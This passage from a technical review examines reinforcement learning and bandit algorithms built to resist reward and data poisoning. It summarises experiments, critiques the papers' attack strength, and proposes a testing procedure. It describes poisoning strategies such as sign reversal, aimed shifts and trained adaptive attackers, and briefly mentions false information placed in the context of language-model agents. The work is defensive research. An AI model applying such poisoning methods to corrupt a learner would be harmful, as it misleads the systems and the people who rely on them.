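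If the next state is worth either 10 or 0, and 90 of 100 records show the good outcome, the 10% quantile is about 8.6 and the 90% quantile is about 9.4. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, they are 8.96 and 9.04. Song and colleagues prove that this shift shrinks like 1/√N for any fixed quantile level. A worst-case set with a fixed radius of 0.1 would give 8 in both cases.

The level itself also changes over time. In the k-th stage of learning, the level for a pair is

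1 − c · (visits to the pair / average visits per pair) · ln(2k)/√k,

or a fixed minimum if that is higher. A larger c makes the learner cautious for longer. With c = 1 and a minimum of 0.2, the levels are:

| Stage | Pair with average visits | Pair with a tenth of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The learner is therefore cautious at first about state-action pairs with typical visit counts and becomes optimistic about them later. It becomes optimistic about rarely visited pairs much sooner.

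With c = 1/√(SA), the regret over a long run of T steps is of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)², up to logarithmic factors. This regret is averaged over environments drawn from the learner's prior distribution, so the guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds for every environment.

Song and colleagues tested the method on two problems, with 100 runs each. RiverSwim is a row of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. With ten states, learners with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start. The changing level led to more visits to the far end and lower regret than posterior sampling, a standard method that plans with one model drawn from the posterior. The other problem was a version of Frozen Lake where caution helps because a shortcut usually ends in a hole. The changing level again had lower regret than posterior sampling. Among the fixed levels,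 0.3 was generally better than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3, so too much caution could also reduce reward.

The posterior is computed as if every record were true, which makes this approach unsafe under lasting corruption. If false records keep the observed frequency of a good outcome at 0.6 when its true probability is 0.8, the posterior narrows around 0.6. After 10,000 records, even its 99% quantile is about 0.61.

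## Testing the methods in experiments

The bounds in the earlier sections leave out constants, so a designer can't use them to work out how large a bonus should be in a run of a few hundred rounds. The designer can find the size through experiments, but only if they include an attack that would mislead an unprotected learner, and several of the published tests don't include one.

### Reversed rewards at the start of a run

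In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested their variance-weighted regression on a linear bandit with 20 features and 20 actions. The adversary reverses the sign of every mean reward in the first k rounds, much as in the one-dimensional example that no bonus corrects, and leaves all later rewards uncorrupted. The actions change from round to round at first, so an unprotected learner quickly picks up the false parameters. The action set then stays fixed, and the learner tends to repeat the same poor action.

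The results are averages over ten trials at each of several corruption levels C, from 0 to 900. The comparison included ordinary OFUL, weighted OFUL without protection against corruption, and a robust version that is given C and enlarges its confidence set accordingly. A "multi-level" version is not given C and in each round picks at random between confidence sets for different corruption levels. On clean data, the multi-level version had higher regret than OFUL and weighted OFUL. From C = 180 upwards, it had much lower regret than both, and only slightly higher regret than the robust version that is given C.

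The paper overstates its corruption levels. It counts each corrupted round as 2 units, the most that reversing the rewards could change them. But random actions in 20 dimensions have mean rewards close to zero, so the largest change in a round is about 0.56 on average. The paper's definition of corruption also divides this change by 1.5, so a stated level of 180 corresponds to a real one of about 33.

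### Bonuses taken from the theory

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, compared several robust bandit algorithms with AT-DPT, a neural network that learns "in context". They trained the network on many bandit problems to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. It trained alongside attackers that learned to falsify its rewards. In a new problem, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through the growing record in its input.

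In the basic attack, the attacker corrupts each reward with probability ε by adding an amount that is fixed for each action. A penalty keeps the combined size of these amounts near 3. All results are averages over ten runs.

For linear bandits with two features and ten actions, the robust competitor was CRLinUCB, a version of LinUCB by Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022) that needs an upper bound on the total corruption. Sasnauskas and colleagues first used the recommended bound, which is ε times the attack size times the number of rounds. The results were poor, so they also tried that bound divided by the number of rounds, and a value in between. The table gives the regret on clean data and under attackers trained against plain LinUCB:

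| Learner | Clean data | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.5 | 7.6 | 35.2 |
| CRLinUCB, recommended bound | 110.9 | 103.1 | 108.0 |
| CRLinUCB, intermediate bound | 34.1 | 17.4 | 53.3 |
| CRLinUCB, bound divided by rounds | 2.9 | 10.2 | 35.6 |
| AT-DPT | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

With the recommended bound, CRLinUCB's regret on clean data is about 32 times that of LinUCB. The attack hardly changes CRLinUCB's regret, which suggests that the rewards have little influence on its choices. Dividing the bound by the number of rounds restores good performance on clean data but removes the protection against attack. At ε = 0.4, this version does no better than plain LinUCB, even though the attackers trained only against LinUCB.

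The test is hard for any method with a tolerance because the false rewards never stop. At ε = 0.4, the attacker can also shift an action's average reward by up to 0.4 · 3 = 1.2. The theory behind the recommended bound may also be at fault, since Zhao and colleagues think the proof for CRLinUCB is flawed.

The other robust algorithms also needed changes. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested them over 500 rounds on five arms with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking arms at random gives an expected regret of about 167. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm and plays the highest, had a regret of 9 without corruption. A robust version adds a term for a chosen tolerance. With the tolerance of 12.7 that its inventors recommend for unknown corruption, its regret without corruption was 49. The best tolerance in the tests, 0.5, reduced this to 10.5 but lowered the regret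 under attack only slightly, from 94 to 91 at ε = 0.4.

Niss and Tewari's crUCB, which is UCB with a trimmed mean, can fail when an arm has only one recorded reward. Trimming removes that reward, and the algorithm can then take the arm's mean to be zero. Because the exploration bonus is finite, the learner may then neglect the arm. With trimming set for ε = 0.1, the clean regret was 79. It fell to 9 when Sasnauskas and colleagues made the bonus infinite until some rewards remained after trimming.

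### How the attacker changes the result

The kind of attack mattered more than the number of false rewards. The figures below are for the five-armed bandit with one reward in ten falsified. The adaptive attacker is itself a neural network that uses the learner's past actions and rewards.

| Learner | Clean data | Random shifts | Trained fixed shifts | Trained adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
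| UCB | 16 | 18 | 29 | 104 |
| crUCB, modified | 9 | 11 | 19 | 67 |
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed shifts | 12 | 15 | 14 | 45 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attackers | 17 | 21 | 20 | 22 |

A designer who tested only random shifts would conclude that UCB needs no protection. The table also shows why a clean baseline matters. Under fixed shifts, crUCB has 10 less regret than UCB, but its regret is already 7 lower on clean data. The attack adds 13 to UCB's regret and 10 to crUCB's.

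AT-DPT has an advantage over the other learners because it learns in training what typical problems look like, including which rewards are plausible. But its protection depends on the attacks it trained on. At ε = 0.4, the version trained on fixed shifts has a regret of 88 against an adaptive attacker, close to UCB's 94.

The paper also tests ordinary Q-learning on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. Q-learning earned 225 per episode when an attacker trained against it could falsify 40% of rewards, and 226 on clean data. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker can change a reward by at most 1. The better goal still gives at least 1.6 on average and the other at most 1.4, so the false rewards can't reverse their order. Q-learning also scored far below what was possible even on clean data, which left the attack little to reduce.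 An episode has 200 steps, and a learner that went straight to the better goal would earn at least 380. The test doesn't allow the much larger false rewards that Maity and Mitra's trimmed means are meant to handle.

### Corrupted datasets for simulated robots

Offline tests commonly use three simulated robots called Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Researchers corrupt part of a dataset, train a policy on it and measure the policy's reward in the uncorrupted simulator.

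Ye and colleagues tested their uncertainty weights in this way. They could not compute the exact uncertainty for neural networks, so they trained ten networks to predict Q-values and used the spread of the predictions. Each record gets the weight 1/σ², where σ is μ times the spread, limited to between 1 and 10, so no record can lose more than 99% of its weight. Without the weights, the method is an existing pessimistic learner called MSG, so comparing it with MSG isolates the effect of the weights.

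The tests covered twelve combinations of robot and attack, with 10% to 30% of the rewards or next states falsified. The average reward over ten random seeds was 2,213 with the weights and 1,084 without them, an improvement of 104%. However, Halfcheetah dominates this average because its rewards are by far the largest. Without Halfcheetah, the improvement is 53%, and on Hopper alone it ranges from 15% to 36%.

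The theory derives the weights from the total corruption, but Ye and colleagues tuned μ, choosing one of five values for each of the twelve combinations. The chosen values, between 0.2 and 1.0, do not clearly increase with the amount of corruption. Someone who has only a corrupted dataset may have no clean simulator for choosing a value.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, falsified 30% of the records and also attacked the recorded states and actions. Their scores are 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert one. These are averages over all three robots and four kinds of false data, with four random seeds:

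| Method | Approach | Random errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | imitates every recorded action | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| MSG | pessimism | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| EDAC | pessimism | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| CQL | pessimism | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | imitates better actions more | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Robust IQL | the same, with three changes | 60.0 | 56.2 |

Pessimism that accounts only for missing data doesn't protect against false data. EDAC lost about 70% of its clean score, which implies a clean score of about 75, slightly above robust IQL. On Walker2d, even 10% corruption badly harmed EDAC and MSG.

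IQL estimates values only for recorded actions. It then trains the policy to imitate these actions, giving much more weight to those that look better than average. Errors in the estimated values can change how strongly the policy imitates an action, but they can't make it imitate unrecorded actions. Yang and colleagues identify this imitation step as the main reason for IQL's robustness.

False next states still defeat IQL. On Hopper, random errors in the next states reduced its score to 1.3. A false next state can have an extreme estimated value, which produces occasional huge errors in the Bellman update. Robust IQL makes three changes:

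1. It rescales the states so that features with large numbers don't dominate.
2. It fits the Q-values with the Huber loss.
3. IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the lower value, which can push the estimates down without end when next states are false. Robust IQL trains more networks and uses a chosen quantile of their predictions.

With these changes, the score on Hopper rose to 51.5. When Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, removing the Huber loss hurt performance the most. Robust IQL was best in nine of the twelve settings with random errors. One exception was Hopper with false recorded actions, where Robust IQL scored 90.6 and EDAC scored 100.8.

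The adversarial reward attacks in both studies are milder than they sound. They multiply the rewards of randomly chosen records by a negative number. Yang and colleagues reverse the sign in 30% of the records, so the average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one. Ye and colleagues multiply 20% of Walker2d's rewards by −3, so the factor is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Because both factors are positive, the attacks make learning noisier but don't change which policy is best. A worst-case adversary would also concentrate on rare actions instead of choosing records at random.

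### A test procedure

These results suggest how a designer could test a learner with a tolerance c̄ in a small problem with known true values:

1. Start at C = 0, with an unprotected learner and a random one for comparison. This step alone exposes the theory-based setting of CRLinUCB.
2. Keep c̄ fixed and raise C to several times c̄. Add up the actual changes to get C, since an upper limit can be far too high.
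3. Spend the same C in different ways. In the two-arm example with a million rounds, 110 false rewards in random rounds would change the better arm's average by about 0.0001. The same number aimed at that arm's first pulls defeats UCB. In a fixed dataset the order of the records doesn't matter, so the false ones should go to a rare action instead. At least one attack should make a worse action look better than the best one.
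4. Vary c̄ while C stays fixed, including at zero. If c̄ equals C in every run, the cost of the tolerance and the cost of the corruption are impossible to separate.
5. Count the runs in which an upper bound falls below the true value at any time. For δ = 0.01 and C ≤ c̄, this should happen in at most 1% of runs. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, so the usual ten trials are far too few.

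For the two-arm example, a calculation shows what steps 2 and 4 should find. The adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 at every pull until the learner stays with the worse arm for nearly all of the run:

| Tolerance c̄ | Limit on clean regret | Corruption at which the learner fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 100 |
| 10 | 320 | 130 |
| 110 | 640 | 400 |
| 707 | 2,200 | 1,700 |

When regret is plotted against C with c̄ fixed, it stays low and then jumps. If it jumps before C reaches c̄, the bonus is too small for the corruption levels it was meant to cover. In runs where the bonus is too small, regret becomes linear in time.

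A designer can find a bonus that is too large by plotting clean regret against c̄ and looking for the point where it rises well above the unprotected learner's. Another sign is high regret that hardly depends on C. CRLinUCB, for example, had a regret of 111 on clean data and 108 under attack.

The count in step 5 can't replace these plots. In the one-dimensional example with reversed signs, the learner fails even when the upper bounds are valid. Conversely, a bonus smaller than the theory requires may occasionally fail the count without much effect on regret.

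### Neural policies

The procedure is harder with neural networks because the true optimal values are unknown. The designer can only compare the value the learner predicts for its policy with the reward the policy earns in a clean simulator. If a pessimistic learner's prediction is often too high, its penalty is too small.

The spread between networks is also only a rough substitute for a confidence interval. Ye and colleagues show that it matches the usual bonus with linear features and Gaussian noise. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues found a larger spread on falsified records than on clean ones, which is encouraging. But if the false records are consistent with each other, networks that all fit them may give similar estimates and still be wrong.

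Damage can also go unnoticed in short training runs. In some of Ye and colleagues' tests, the pessimistic learners EDAC and SAC-N improved at first and then collapsed. They suggest that the effect of false data builds up over repeated Bellman updates. Their runs lasted three million updates, so 300 repetitions take a lot of computation.

The networks in these tests are also small. Ye and colleagues use three layers of 256 units. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that corrupted data is also a problem for language-model agents, because outsiders can put false information into their context, but the transformer in their own bandit tests has four layers and represents each input by 32 numbers. In their most complex test, the learner sees a simulated room with four boxes in images of 25 × 25 pixels. With 40% of rewards open to attack, their method, AT-DPT, earned 105 per episode, compared with 113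 on clean data. PPO, a standard learner for neural policies, fell from 124 to 84. The margins of error for AT-DPT were 16 and 24, so ten runs were too few to tell whether the attack had harmed it.
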